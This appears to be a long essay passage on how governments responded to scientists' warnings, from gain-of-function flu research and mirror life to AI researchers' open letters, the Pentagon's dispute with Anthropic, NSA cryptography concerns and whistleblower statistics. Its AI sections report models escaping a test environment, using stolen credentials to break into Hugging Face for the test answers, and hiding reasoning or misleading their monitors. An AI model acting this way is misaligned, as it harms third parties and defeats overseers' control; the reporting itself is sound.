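Lipsitch and Thomas Inglesby, a biosecurity expert, tried to supply the missing numbers. Their estimate has two inputs. From records of infections in high-containment laboratories, they put the chance of starting a pandemic at between 0.01 and 0.1 per cent for each laboratory in each year. They expected such a pandemic to kill between 2 million and 1.4 billion people, in the figures quoted by *Gain-of-Function Research*, an ethical analysis. The expected number of deaths per laboratory-year is the product of the two:

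lowest estimate = 0.0001 × 2 million = 200

highest estimate = 0.001 × 1.4 billion = 1.4 million

The published lower figure is 2,000, but a pandemic that killed 2 million people would give 200. The 2 million is probably a slip for 20 million, which would give both the 2,000 and the lower figure in a second calculation, made per worker.

Fouchier started from the same infection data but calculated that his own work would cause a pandemic once every 33 billion years. Lipsitch and Inglesby's lowest estimate of the risk was over three million times higher.

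The two sides disagreed mainly about the chance of an escape. Lipsitch and Inglesby assumed that a laboratory making these viruses would have about the same accident rate as other high-containment laboratories. Fouchier reduced that rate to allow for the special precautions in his own laboratory. Some reduction was reasonable, because the average includes less careful laboratories. But multiplying the benefits of several precautions justifies a very low estimate only if they fail independently, and a worker who does not notice an infection may get past several of them at once. Fouchier's estimate was also so small that no safety record could confirm it.

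During the pause, the government commissioned a third estimate from the consultancy Gryphon Scientific. It put the annual chance of an accidental pandemic from all such research in the United States at 0.002 to 0.1 per cent, according to *Existential Risk and Cost-Effective Biosecurity*. This is closer to Lipsitch and Inglesby's estimate than to Fouchier's, though it is lower than Lipsitch and Inglesby's when theirs is scaled up to several laboratories. *Modeling the effects of routine screening for accidental lab-acquired infections* counts 14 laboratories worldwide working on altered bird flu in 2017. At Lipsitch and Inglesby's rate, the chance that one of them would start a pandemic was between about 1 in 700 and 1 in 70 a year.

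Such escapes happen with natural viruses. Laboratory infections with the original SARS virus occurred in Singapore, Taiwan and Beijing in 2003 and 2004, and health workers contained all three. The critics were therefore right that accidents were a serious possibility, but nobody could estimate the expected number of deaths to within a factor of a thousand.

### The end of the pause

In December 2017, during President Trump's first term, the health department replaced the pause with a review. A departmental panel above the NIH would examine the riskiest proposals before the agency could fund them.

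The review satisfied few critics. Britschgi, a reporter for the libertarian magazine *Reason*, writes in *The Trump Administration Misses Key Deadlines for Imposing Restrictions on Gain-of-Function Research* (2025) that the panel saw only a handful of experiments and let nearly all of them go ahead unchanged. It never saw the NIH-funded work on bat coronaviruses at the Wuhan Institute of Virology in China. The NIH maintained that this work did not meet the definition, so the NIH was deciding whether its own grants needed outside review.

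### COVID-19 and national blame

COVID-19 appeared in Wuhan in late 2019. The virus may have reached people from animals sold at a market, or it may have escaped from a laboratory. In June 2025 an advisory group to the World Health Organization concluded that the available evidence favoured transmission from animals. The group could not rule out a laboratory accident, because China had not shared the information it needed about early patients, the market and the Wuhan laboratories.

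The US and Chinese governments treated the origin of COVID-19 as a question of blame. In March 2020 a Chinese foreign ministry spokesman suggested that the US Army had brought the virus to Wuhan, and Trump began calling it "the Chinese virus". In April 2025 the White House turned the government's COVID-19 website into a page arguing that the virus had leaked from a laboratory. Later that month China published a white paper suggesting that the virus might have started in the United States.

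The Chinese state controlled its scientists directly. In January 2020 officials closed Zhang Yongzhen's laboratory in Shanghai for "rectification" the day after his team released the first genome of the virus, which other countries needed to design tests and vaccines. From March, Chinese researchers needed official approval to publish on the virus's origin. These controls suppressed evidence as well as opinion. They also hurt any Chinese scientist wrongly suspected of causing a laboratory accident, because nobody abroad could check the evidence.

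American scientists could publish what they liked, but politicians and some colleagues treated their conclusions about the origin of Covid-19 as a sign of political loyalty. In February 2020, 27 scientists published a statement in *The Lancet* condemning "conspiracy theories" that the virus did not have a natural origin. The statement did not mention that Peter Daszak, who organised it, ran a charity that had passed NIH money to the Wuhan Institute of Virology. For the next year, anyone who took the possibility of a laboratory accident seriously risked looking like a Trump supporter. In May 2021, Lipsitch and 17 other scientists asked in *Science* for a proper investigation of both a natural origin and a laboratory accident.

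After Republicans won the House of Representatives, the pressure shifted to virologists who had argued for a natural origin. A committee summoned them and accused them of a cover-up. Daszak lost the most. The NIH had already ended his grant in April 2020, a week after Trump promised to end it. Government auditors later found that the agency had not followed its own rules when it ended the grant, but also that it and Daszak's charity had supervised the research poorly. In January 2025 the health department barred him from federal funding for five years.

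### From review to prohibition

In May 2024 the Biden administration issued new rules for risky pathogen research, prompted by the pandemic and by concern about the Wuhan grants, according to Science's *White House overhauls rules for risky pathogen studies* (2024). The rules required special review for more experiments. Lipsitch gave them an A minus in Zimmer and Mueller (2024), though he was disappointed that the public would not learn the details of the riskiest projects. Epstein found a more serious gap, which was that the rules dropped a principle the health department had followed since 2013. The department had refused to fund the creation of a flu virus that could not plausibly evolve in nature, because the laboratory would then be the only likely source of an outbreak.

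The rules never took effect. On 5 May 2025, the day before they were due to start, Trump signed an order telling officials to replace them. The order, *Improving the Safety and Security of Biological Research* (White House, 2025), accuses the Biden administration of "recklessness" for funding research in China, without mentioning that Trump's first administration had ended the pause. It cut off funding for dangerous experiments in "countries of concern", such as China, and suspended such experiments in the United States until new rules were ready.

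Officials carried out the suspension badly. In July 2025 the NIH stopped about 40 projects. The Treatment Action Group, a health advocacy organisation, counted at least 22 on tuberculosis, which spreads slowly and is treatable. Hardly any of the 40 involved viruses. Ebright, by now one of the best-known opponents of gain-of-function research, told Britschgi that NIH staff in virology had "simply nullified" the order by not reporting their projects. In August the NIH dismissed two critics it had hired to advise on the new rules. One of them, Edward Hammond, said the White House had asked for his removal.

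The new rules were due that September and arrived in July 2026. The *United States Government Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026) bans federal funding for research that makes a germ more harmful, contagious or resistant to treatment, or produces any of four other outcomes, if the result could seriously damage society. It applies to any pathogen, not just those on a list. If an experiment might produce a banned outcome, a new review board must advise before an agency can fund it. Researchers and institutions that break the rules can lose federal funding for up to five years.

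The agencies had until mid-November to issue detailed guidance. The suspensions of 2025 continue until that guidance and the review board are in place. Huxiu (2026), a Chinese news site, reported in September that the 40 projects were still on hold. Purely computational research, including the use of artificial intelligence to design new organisms, is exempt, although a government group will monitor it.

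The policy is less strict than the word "prohibited" suggests. Under a footnote, officials should weigh the harm against any benefit for medicines and vaccines, so a scientist may not know in advance whether an experiment is banned. The agencies that fund the research also set up the review board and make the final decision. Lipsitch said in Reardon (2026), *New U.S. Rules On Risky Pathogen Research Draw Mixed Reviews*, that the rules could turn out anywhere from "too permissive to too restrictive". Gigi Gronvall, a biosecurity expert at Johns Hopkins University, thinks their purpose is to discourage infectious disease research in general. The American Society for Microbiology objected that shutting down broad categories of work would leave the country less able to respond to outbreaks, according to CIDRAP's *Feds shut down ‘dangerous’ gain-of-function research, tighten oversight of foreign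 collaboration*.

### Argument or political realignment

The critics had already won a funding pause under Obama and stricter rules under Biden by argument. The seven outcomes in Trump's order also come almost word for word from a 2012 policy that built on the biosecurity board's advice. But the critics had not won a ban, or a reviewer fully independent of the agencies that funded the work.

The ban owed more to politics. Trump's choices to run the NIH and the health department, Jay Bhattacharya and Robert F. Kennedy Jr., both believed that gain-of-function research had caused the pandemic. The order also let Trump blame both China and the previous administration. The scientific case against altering bird flu had not changed since 2014, and the origin of COVID-19 remained unproven. A government that adopts a warning for political reasons may also apply it for political reasons, which would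 explain why the order was firmest about China. Ebright, who had welcomed the order as a "major step", complained that the experiments were "just as dangerous" in the United States.

### Mirror life

The dispute over bird flu began after the NIH had paid for the experiments and the teams had written up their results, but scientists warned about mirror life before anyone had created it.

Many of the molecules in living things could exist in two forms that mirror each other, like a left and a right hand, but life uses only one form of each. A mirror microbe would be built from the opposite forms. In December 2024, 38 scientists warned in *Science* that immune systems and natural predators might not recognise such an organism, so it could spread unchecked among people, animals and plants. They thought nobody could make one for at least a decade, and asked funders not to support attempts. One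 of them, Kate Adamala, had been working towards a mirror cell and stopped.

Nineteen months later, the American policy listed the creation of mirror organisms among the research the government would not fund. The critics of altered flu viruses had waited more than ten years for a similar ban. Officials could easily accept the warning about mirror life because no agency had to stop a large programme or admit that it had endangered the public. The scientists who knew most about the work were also asking to stop it, so no group like Scientists for Science had laboratories to defend.

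Mirror organisms appear only in a footnote to rules that the administration was already writing about other research, so the speed of the ban is weaker evidence than it seems that early warnings work. Huxiu reports that scientists disagree about banning the work at this stage, and that no government has yet banned it by law. The American rule withholds federal money but does not stop a company or a private donor from paying for the research.

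## AI researchers' warnings as AI became a contest between states, 2018 to 2026

The American government halted dangerous pathogen experiments by withholding grants, but it cannot halt frontier AI research that way because companies pay for most of it. When AI researchers first objected in large numbers to a military use of AI, they took the objection to their employer.

In 2017 the Pentagon started Project Maven to pick out objects in drone footage automatically, and Google was one of its contractors. In the spring of 2018 about 4,000 Google employees signed a letter against the work, and around a dozen resigned. That June Google announced that it would not renew the contract, and it published principles that ruled out building AI for weapons. The Pentagon continued the project with other contractors.

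Officials increasingly described AI as a contest with China. In November 2024 a commission that advises Congress on China recommended a programme like the Manhattan Project to build artificial general intelligence, AI that can match people at most mental work. In February 2025 Google dropped its ban on using AI for weapons and surveillance, as Axios' *Google, OpenAI workers push for military AI limits* notes. That July the White House published an AI action plan titled "Winning the Race". It also called for research on how to understand and control AI systems, so officials did not yet treat safety work as a threat to the race.

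### Silence as a condition of leaving

OpenAI made the clearest attempt to silence AI researchers in these years, and it had little to do with China. The company asked departing employees to promise never to criticise it, and those who refused risked losing shares they had already earned. Daniel Kokotajlo, a researcher who no longer trusted OpenAI to behave responsibly, refused to sign even though he expected it to cost him most of his family's wealth. When the terms became public in May 2024, OpenAI dropped them and said it had never taken back anyone's vested shares.

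The next month 13 current and former employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind, six of them anonymous, published an open letter claiming a "right to warn". They asked AI companies to stop enforcing such promises, to set up an anonymous way to report concerns to boards and regulators, to tolerate open criticism, and not to retaliate against people who went public after other routes had failed. They argued that ordinary whistleblower laws did not help them, because those laws mostly protect people who report crimes, and many of the risks they worried about came from legal activity.

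OpenAI's terms prevented dissent at an earlier stage than any of the four steps of marginalisation. A former employee who signed the agreement would not write a petition at all, so nobody would have to stop one, as officials did in 1945.

Two resignations in February 2026 showed that AI researchers could now voice their concerns publicly when they left. Mrinank Sharma, who led a safeguards research team at Anthropic, wrote in a public letter that the world was in peril from AI and other crises, and that he had seen how hard it was to let values govern actions. Two days later Zoë Hitzig, a researcher at OpenAI, announced that she had quit over its plan to put advertisements in ChatGPT. Neither is known to have been penalized. Both were worried about commercial pressure, and neither blamed the government.

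### The Pentagon and Anthropic

The government's own dispute with an AI company began the same month. Anthropic sold its model, Claude, to the Pentagon under terms that prohibited its use for lethal autonomous warfare and for mass surveillance of Americans. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026) takes the sequence from a later court opinion:

- In January 2026 the defence secretary, Pete Hegseth, told his department to put "any lawful use" language into its AI contracts.
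- On 24 February he met Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, and gave him three days to accept such a term. Anthropic refused on 26 February.
- On 3 March Hegseth formally determined that using Claude in the department's systems presented a significant "supply chain risk". Three days later an official ordered its removal within 180 days.

Anthropic objected to autonomous weapons partly on technical grounds, saying that AI was not yet reliable enough to use in them safely, and to domestic surveillance on the grounds of rights. Reuters' *US appeals court upholds Pentagon’s blacklisting of Anthropic* (2026) reports that Hegseth and President Trump accused the company of endangering American lives with ideological posturing. They were applying a loyalty test, because they treated a claim about reliability as a sign of whose side the company was on.

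Employees of rival companies supported Anthropic in an open letter, "We Will Not Be Divided". By the evening of Anthropic's refusal, more than 160 people at Google and more than 40 at OpenAI had signed, some anonymously. They warned that the Pentagon was trying to divide the companies "with fear that the other will give in", and asked their own leaders to stand together. Those numbers were small, given that Google's parent company employed nearly 200,000 people and 4,000 had signed the letter against Maven.

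OpenAI made its own deal with the Pentagon within hours of the government's action against Anthropic. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, said the deal respected similar limits, but he had not held out alongside Anthropic as the signers wanted. This was the second step on the scale of marginalisation, because the employees' managers heard them but overruled them.

Anthropic's treatment looks like the fourth step, punishment, but two courts disagreed about whether it was. Hegseth had used two different laws, so Anthropic brought two cases. On 27 August Judge Rita Lin, in San Francisco, struck down one designation. According to *Judge* (Huamani, 2026), she found that officials had wanted to "make a public example" of Anthropic for its "arrogance" in criticising them, and had no articulable reason to think it would sabotage its model. She also blocked Trump's government-wide ban on Claude and Hegseth's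 order barring military contractors from doing any business with the company.

A week later a Pentagon official announced that Anthropic was still a designated risk (Washington Examiner, *Pentagon confirms Anthropic remains a ‘supply chain risk’ despite court ruling*, 2026). On 25 September the federal appeals court in Washington upheld the other designation by two votes to one and rejected the claim of retaliation. Judge Gregory Katsas wrote that the Pentagon "reasonably feared" that Anthropic might alter Claude to stop it from doing authorised work (quoted in Huamani, *Federal court says US government can label Anthropic a supply chain risk*, 2026). Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, expects the full court to rehear the case because it has reversed three major pro-executive rulings since 2018.

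Katsas had a point. Government lawyers had told Lin that an AI model is too large and opaque for the Pentagon to inspect the way it inspects hardware, so the military has to trust whoever trains it. A general might well worry about a supplier with moral objections to the mission. But the Pentagon has to trust every AI supplier the same way, and Anthropic had stated its limits openly in a contract.

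The Pentagon could also have protected itself by buying from another company, much as Rabi thought the Atomic Energy Commission could simply have stopped consulting Oppenheimer. A ban on all business with military contractors goes well beyond that, so Lin's account of the motive explains the wider penalties more convincingly than it explains the removal of Claude from military systems. Anthropic says the designation cost it billions of dollars in lost business. Unlike Oppenheimer, it had many other customers, and its lawyers could fight in open court.

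### The request of July 2026

While it was fighting Anthropic over the military's use of AI, the administration also began to control which models the company could release. On 7 April Anthropic revealed that an unreleased model, Claude Mythos, could find and exploit security flaws that had gone unnoticed for nearly two decades in widely used software. This prompted the administration to act as a gatekeeper, according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown*. Over the summer Anthropic had to suspend two models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5, for several weeks to comply with export controls. OpenAI had to delay the full release of GPT-5.6 after officials decided that it had similar abilities. Nolan (2026) writes in *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta* that the government did all this with few rules and little transparency.

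Then, on 21 July, OpenAI disclosed that its models had escaped from a closed environment while taking a cybersecurity test. They found a previously unknown flaw that gave them access to the internet, and used stolen credentials to break into the AI company Hugging Face and take the test answers.

A week later employees of the leading AI companies published a short statement called "Pacing the Frontier". They wrote that companies might be close to automating AI research, and that AI could then improve faster than anyone's ability to understand or control it. Because every company and country was under pressure not to slow down alone, they asked the American government to back international work on "technical and governance tools needed to deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development".

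The signatories did not yet ask anyone to slow down, and some were not sure that slowing down would ever be wise. The Decoder's *Frontier AI developers urge international coordination to pace automated research* reports that Danny Sawyer of Google thought deliberate pacing might do more harm than good, but preferred having a plan to reacting in panic during a crisis. John Schulman, chief scientist of Thinking Machines, wanted companies to design the mechanisms voluntarily before the government stepped in.

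Within about a day 1,224 people had signed. The blogger thezvi, in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter Calls For Being Able to Pace the Frontier*, quotes a count of the signatures by company, with staff numbers taken from LinkedIn:

| Company | Signatures | Staff | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 546 | 5,567 | 9.8% |
| OpenAI | 350 | 10,473 | 3.3% |
| Google DeepMind and other Google signers | 199 | 10,219 | 1.9% |

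These shares are low, but the signatories included Amodei, four other Anthropic co-founders, and the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta. OpenAI and Anthropic endorsed the statement. Staff who did not sign may have disagreed or never seen it, so the table cannot show what most employees thought.

Even with that support, many signatories withheld their names. In a copy of the list that akrolsmir (2026) saved on the first day, in *Pacing the Frontier*, 267 of the 1,134 signatories, almost a quarter, were anonymous. Some may have feared their managers, though that is hard to believe of people at Anthropic, whose chief executive had signed. They may just as easily have wanted to avoid online abuse or trouble with a future employer.

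The strongest criticism came from people who thought the warning too weak. Nate Soares, who runs the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, called the statement "softpedaling". He objected that its opening line, which says only that a good outcome "is not guaranteed", would be a strange way for engineers to describe a bridge many of them expected to collapse. He described the text fairly, but a blunter statement would have lost signatories like Sawyer, and the government could then have dismissed it more easily.

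### September: the resignation and the replies

In early September several insiders publicly made points that the July statement had left out. On 6 September Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, wrote that no laboratory had solved monitoring and alignment (making AI pursue the goals its developers intend) well enough to keep "scaling at maximum speed for much longer". Axios' *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race* reports that OpenAI had already paused parts of its development after the Hugging Face breach.

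Two days later Jacob Coxon, who had spent three years training models at OpenAI and Anthropic, resigned from Anthropic. He wrote on X, "Neither company is acting responsibly." He said the people building AI sincerely believed it could kill everyone by the end of the decade, and that executives softened this in public but admitted their fear in private. Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment research at Anthropic, replied that Coxon was right. Hubinger put the chance that AI would kill all humans within ten years at more than 10 per cent, and said Anthropic did not yet have a plan for aligning AI far more capable than people. A second Anthropic research lead, Samuel Marks, agreed, according to Axios' *Anthropic insiders warn AI could kill all humans* (2026).

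Anthropic is not known to have penalised either man, and Amodei soon published an essay calling on the industry to slow down. A few days before Coxon resigned, the New York State Assembly (2026) had published a statement in which the lawmakers behind three state AI safety laws called on the companies to agree immediately on a common pace.

The federal government responded with hostility. On the day Coxon resigned, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said, "We can't pause. You can't, because the Chinese won't pause." If China pulled ahead on AI, he added, "then nothing else matters." Trump called the demands for a slowdown a "hoax" that would weaken the country against China, according to The New Voice of Ukraine's *AI safety concerns spark researcher-management rift over model risks*. By November he was saying he did not mind guardrails, as long as they did not leave the United States far behind.

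Bessent's second remark is close to a textbook case of securitisation. If nothing else matters once China is ahead, no risk from the technology itself can count against going faster. Yet neither he nor Trump acted against the researchers. Officials heard the warning and overruled it, which is the second step on the scale. Whether they weighed it seriously depends on how good the officials' argument was.

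### Whether a pause would give China the lead

Bessent's argument is stronger than his wording suggests. The July signatories had conceded that a company or country that slows down alone may fall behind. Chinese developers publish models that anyone can download and run, and the best American models are only some months ahead. A year-long American pause could erase that lead, and China's next models would still have the unsolved safety problems.

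A joint pause would depend on China keeping its word, and the Soviet Union secretly broke the 1972 ban on germ weapons. Fermi and Rabi's proposed pledge on the hydrogen bomb relied on detecting tests from far away, but nobody has yet shown a way to detect a forbidden training run in a data centre as reliably.

The economic cost would also be large. According to Axios, about 40 per cent of the stock market is now tied to expectations about AI.

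These are good reasons not to stop alone, but they are much weaker against the July request, because the signatories had asked for help developing the tools that a reliable agreement would need. Bessent instead rejected an immediate American pause, which they had not requested. The Scientific Panel's reply to the Franck Report had likewise addressed a different proposal from the one it was given. Bessent may be right that China would refuse to slow down, but negotiating with its government would be one way to find out.

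OpenAI researcher Alex Zhao drew a different lesson from the Manhattan Project, warning that governments afraid of falling behind could come to tolerate catastrophic risks. His warning has some support, because the atomic scientists were racing against a German bomb that nobody was building. The comparison is limited because China's AI programme does exist, but it is still a reason to keep checking how close the rival is.

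### What Chinese researchers can say

Outsiders struggle to judge how China would respond, partly because they know little about what its AI researchers think. Eminent Chinese scientists can warn about AI in general terms. At a meeting in Beijing in March 2024, Andrew Yao, a winner of computing's highest award, and several colleagues joined Western researchers such as Yoshua Bengio in proposing "red lines" for AI. One was that no system should be able to copy or improve itself without explicit human approval. The Chinese government had signed an international declaration on AI risks the year before, so these scientists were not defying it.

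Criticising a Chinese company or the state's own AI plans would be a much harder test, and there is no well-known Chinese counterpart to Coxon's resignation. That may mean fewer Chinese researchers are worried, or that they expect to be punished for saying so. The state's treatment of Zhang Yongzhen and other scientists during the pandemic makes the second explanation plausible. The absence of Chinese researchers from "Pacing the Frontier" doesn't show that either explanation is right, since it was written for employees of the leading Western companies and addressed to Washington.

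American officials therefore cannot conclude from Chinese researchers' silence that the researchers are content to race. For the same reason, a decision by China's leaders is more likely to slow the country down than public pressure from scientists.

### The charge of self-interest

Other critics doubt the motives behind the warnings. A company that says its product could end civilisation is also telling investors that the product is extraordinarily powerful. Anthropic held a record stock market flotation in November, two months after Hubinger gave his estimate. An agreed limit on the pace of development could also protect the companies already in front.

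New York assemblyman Alex Bores, who has pushed for stricter rules, points out that technology companies often say one thing and pay lobbyists to do the opposite. A company that truly feared its own models should welcome outside audits, but Bores notes that OpenAI worked to weaken or defeat proposals in several states to make them compulsory.

In *Anthropic Just Threatened to Kill Billions of People. This Is Not Okay*, Newport recalls hearing in 2023 about a former OpenAI engineer who was certain the company was months away from runaway self-improvement. Fortune (2026) complained that posts like Coxon's leave people anxious and unsure what to do.

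Self-interest is a poor explanation for Coxon's conduct. He told Axios he left two months before any of his Anthropic shares would have vested, so he had nothing to gain from raising the company's value (*Anthropic whistleblower gave up his equity to leave the company* (2026)). Self-interest fits the companies better, and people like Hubinger are harder to classify. Someone who sees a one in ten chance that AI will kill everyone and still works for the company needs a good reason. The usual one at Anthropic is that less careful people would otherwise build the technology first. Researchers who warn about the race and officials who dismiss them therefore both use the race argument to justify carrying on.

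Even a sincere warning may be wrong. Hubinger's figure is a personal judgement, unsupported by a calculation like Sakharov's for fallout or Lipsitch and Inglesby's for laboratory accidents. There is better evidence for the narrower warning that companies are losing control of their models in tests. Hugging Face detected the July break-in itself and reported it to the police before OpenAI realised that its own models were responsible. According to PBS, Anthropic announced within about a week that its models had also got into real systems. A company might exaggerate a danger to impress investors, but OpenAI is unlikely to have invented a crime that the victim had already reported. The incidents show that models can get out of a test environment and do damage, but they are much weaker evidence that AI could kill everyone.

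### Warnings that the managers share

Szilard and Woodruff had to get their warnings past managers who disagreed with them, a problem AI researchers have had less often. Altman has told White House officials that they need to be able to slow AI development, and Amodei signed the July statement, so the government heard a version of the warning from people who run AI companies. Obstruction by managers therefore cannot explain why the administration rejected it.

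Researchers also have more leverage over their employers than most of the earlier dissenters had. Curi (2026), in *Inside the AI industry's grassroots rebellion*, reports that the most sought-after researchers are hard to replace and have been offered pay packages worth hundreds of millions of dollars. OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, dropped a plan to give another $25 million to a pro-AI political group that some researchers had criticised. Employees say they also pushed OpenAI towards supporting a transparency bill in Illinois and an auditing bill in California. A source close to the administration complained that the researchers had "neutered" the company. OpenAI says it bases its policies on what it sees in its own technology. Both accounts may be true, and political pressure after the summer's incidents must have contributed too.

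Stalin's physicists were also hard to replace, which protected them but gave them no say over the weapons. OpenAI's researchers have had more influence over their company, probably because they can leave for a competitor. The option to leave does not give them influence over the government, which has not needed to keep them happy.

Employees inside the companies face limits too. On 1 October OpenAI fired three employees for allegedly mishandling sensitive information, saying they had broken the trust it needed to keep its systems safe. If the real reason was dissent, the firings would be an example of the fourth step. Applying Martin's double standard test would require knowing how OpenAI treats people who leak flattering information, which nobody outside the company knows.

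A shared warning can also hide a disagreement about what to do. OpenAI helped to shape the wording of the July statement, which called for no action by OpenAI itself. The disagreement was public by November. In *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe*, Mills (2026) drew on more than two dozen sources familiar with the debates inside the two companies and reported that many employees no longer believed the newest internal models could be released safely. Some thought the companies should stop training new ones altogether. The sources said these models were difficult or impossible to contain in tests, and that some hid their reasoning or wrote misleading explanations for the people monitoring them. Several employees thought executives no longer understood how serious the risks were and feared they would put profit first.

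OpenAI answered that it had adopted new safety requirements that could slow its releases. Anthropic said that keeping a model internal "doesn't make it safe", and that it had delayed training a recent model to improve security. These concessions are real but fall far short of a halt. The employees who want a halt are at the second step with their own managers. Axios' sources were anonymous, so readers cannot tell how many there are or how senior. Their anonymity suggests that some still expect a penalty for speaking by name.

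### The warning that the government acted on

The administration has acted quickly on a different warning from the same companies. During the summer Anthropic, OpenAI and to a lesser extent Google told the National Security Agency (NSA), which breaks foreign codes and protects American ones, that their models were making unexpectedly fast progress on the mathematics behind encryption. The companies had not broken encryption, but thought they plausibly could with enough computing power. VandeHei (2026) reports in *The NSA's secret scramble to slow down AI* that the administration asked them to pause this work, partly because intelligence officials feared that China might steal it.

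On 2 December the NSA publicly urged organisations to move to post-quantum cryptography, newer encryption methods based on different mathematics. Three days later Anthropic (2026) and OpenAI confirmed in a joint statement that their researchers had separately found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. They said the weaknesses posed no immediate threat and did not affect the new standards. The companies had restricted access to the findings and would not publish their methods.

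Reuters then reported more details from two unnamed sources, in a story The Jerusalem Post published as *NSA weights restrictions on AI code-breaking work*. Anthropic had suspended its cryptography research in October and Google in November, and OpenAI had paused too. The NSA was considering three further measures: security clearances for people in the AI industry who do sensitive cryptography, a first look at any significant finding, and limits on what commercial users could ask AI to do. Reuters could not establish whether these would become formal requirements.

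On 8 December the NSA disputed reports that it had asked companies to pause, according to *NSA says it isn't slowing AI* (Barrett, 2026). The companies' joint statement mentions restrictions and close consultation with the government, but no pause. The terms of any pause are therefore uncertain, although the weaknesses and the official alarm about them are well established.

If the reports are right, the government was asking for a slowdown in one kind of AI research while its treasury secretary was saying that a slowdown was impossible. Shafi Goldwasser, a leading cryptographer, used Bessent's argument against the NSA, writing that adversaries would find the same weaknesses whether or not legitimate researchers held back. *AI encryption research spurs government-industry clash over potential restrictions* (Geller, 2026) describes industry and independent experts who also insist that controls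 would damage national security, but this time the race argument did not persuade the officials.

Several things made this warning easier to accept. The companies could show the NSA particular weaknesses, whereas Hubinger could offer only an estimate. The new standards already provided a remedy. The pause covered a narrow field, so it required little sacrifice, like Nixon's decision to give up germ weapons. It also protected the American lead by keeping valuable results away from China. Encryption is also the NSA's own business, and seeing new weaknesses first would help it break codes as well as protect them.

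The government listens to AI researchers' warnings when the danger is concrete and looks like a security threat from a rival, and much less when researchers propose slowing the whole programme. VandeHei reports that the NSA examines unreleased models more thoroughly than the public knows, that the administration has rejected or pulled back several, and that this amounts to something like a secret regulatory regime. If this is true, officials take some of the warnings more seriously in private than Trump's use of the word "hoax" suggests, but outside researchers cannot check which risks officials look for or which they let pass.

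Altman thinks the government is right to decide who does code-breaking research and who sees the results. He may be right, since publishing a working attack could expose banks and private messages before anyone had replaced the old encryption. Officials seldom require security clearances for theoretical science, and an attempt in the 1990s to control encryption software largely failed. If clearances were required for code-breaking research, however, an AI company's cryptographers would need the government's permission to work, as American weapons physicists have since 1946, and an official who disliked what they said about AI could take that permission away.

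## What the record suggests for AI researchers who raise safety concerns

Few AI researchers need a security clearance yet, so those with a safety concern mainly have to consider how their employer will react. The famous cases, from Szilard to Coxon, are a poor guide to how likely each outcome is. In *Insights for an AI Whistleblower Office From 30 Case Studies*, Beri and Baker (2026) tried to provide a better guide by taking a sample of cases.

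### How often whistleblowers suffer

Beri and Baker drew 30 names at random from public lists of notable whistleblowers on Wikipedia and from the Government Accountability Project, an American group that supports whistleblowers. The cases ran from 1978 to 2020 and covered 15 industries. They spent one and a half to three hours on each case, filling in 58 fields, mostly from interviews and press reports. They give many results as ranges because they could not settle every question in every case.

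Between 57 and 67 per cent of the whistleblowers suffered retaliation, most often harassment or unjust dismissal. Speaking up damaged the careers of 43 to 57 per cent, though it helped those of 17 to 30 per cent. Half first told somebody inside the organisation, but at least 83 per cent eventually told an outsider. Only four tried to stay anonymous, and two of them failed.

Researchers cannot use these rates to estimate how likely retaliation is. Both lists include only people whose disclosures succeeded and became well known, and a dismissal or a death threat helps make a story well known, which probably inflates the rates. On the other hand, the lists leave out anyone whose employer silenced them before the story came out. Even an unbiased sample of 30 would have a margin of error of about 18 percentage points.

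The evidence that whistleblowers turn from insiders to outsiders has a similar weakness. If a manager fixes the problem after the first complaint, the person who complained doesn't become a famous whistleblower and so doesn't appear in the sample. Beri and Baker point out that research without this bias has found the same pattern, so it is probably real, but their sample cannot show how often an internal complaint is enough.

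Most disclosures are much less well known. The US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates financial markets and pays for useful tips, received about 24,980 tips in the 2024 financial year and rewarded 47 people. That is about one award for every 530 tips, although awards often relate to tips from earlier years.

Surveys of scientists do not rely on famous cases, but they have other problems. In 2005 Brian Martinson and colleagues reported in *Nature* that 15.5 per cent of about 3,200 American scientists with government health funding admitted that, in the previous three years, they had changed the design, methods or results of a study under pressure from a funder. Some of those changes may have been harmless. In 2006 the Union of Concerned Scientists surveyed about 5,900 scientists at the Food and Drug Administration, which approves medicines. Of the 997 who replied, 18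 per cent said that someone had asked them, for non-scientific reasons, to leave out or alter information or conclusions in an official document. Those roughly 180 people were 3 per cent of everyone the union contacted.

The 2013 Canadian survey, which covered federal scientists in all fields, found a similar share among respondents. Medicines and health research involve no rival power, so scientists can evidently face pressure over their findings even when nobody invokes national security.

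### Choosing a route

A researcher who decides to speak up has several options, which differ in what they require and in what the researcher stands to lose.

| Route | What it needs | What it costs |
|---|---|---|
| Internal dissent procedure | Reviewers outside the author's chain of command who must give an answer | The employer usually learns who objected, and the public learns nothing |
| Legislature | A member with a reason to take up the issue | The author may lose access to officials, and the issue may become partisan |
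| Professional society | Specialists who can see the evidence and agree on a text | Months or years of work |
| Independent measurement | Evidence that the sponsor cannot withhold | Money, time and often legal risk |
| Collective statement | Many signatures, some of them from senior people | A milder text, and exposure for those who sign by name |
| Resignation | Savings or another job, and the freedom to speak afterwards | Pay, unvested shares and access to later evidence |

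The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission has one of the more developed internal procedures for handling dissent, the Differing Professional Opinions Process. Hastings-Woodhouse (2025), in *Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project*, explains that a panel of three reviews each objection. Its members ideally know the subject and work outside the objector's chain of command, and the objector can appeal. A panel like this might have helped Woodruff, whose director decided which of his letters could leave the laboratory. It would have helped Szilard less, because he was not reporting a technical fault. Most agencies with such channels forbid retaliation, but Hastings-Woodhouse notes that it still happens occasionally and that fear of it has often kept people from using the channels.

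Legislators can hear witnesses whom officials would rather ignore, as senators did when Drell and Goldberger contradicted the Pentagon about Safeguard. But Nixon abolished his science advisory committee after some of its members publicly attacked his projects.

AI researchers now have a good opening in Congress. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) describes three bills that would each set up a regulator to test advanced AI and give the government power to block dangerous models. Legislators drafting such bills need people who can explain which tests are meaningful.

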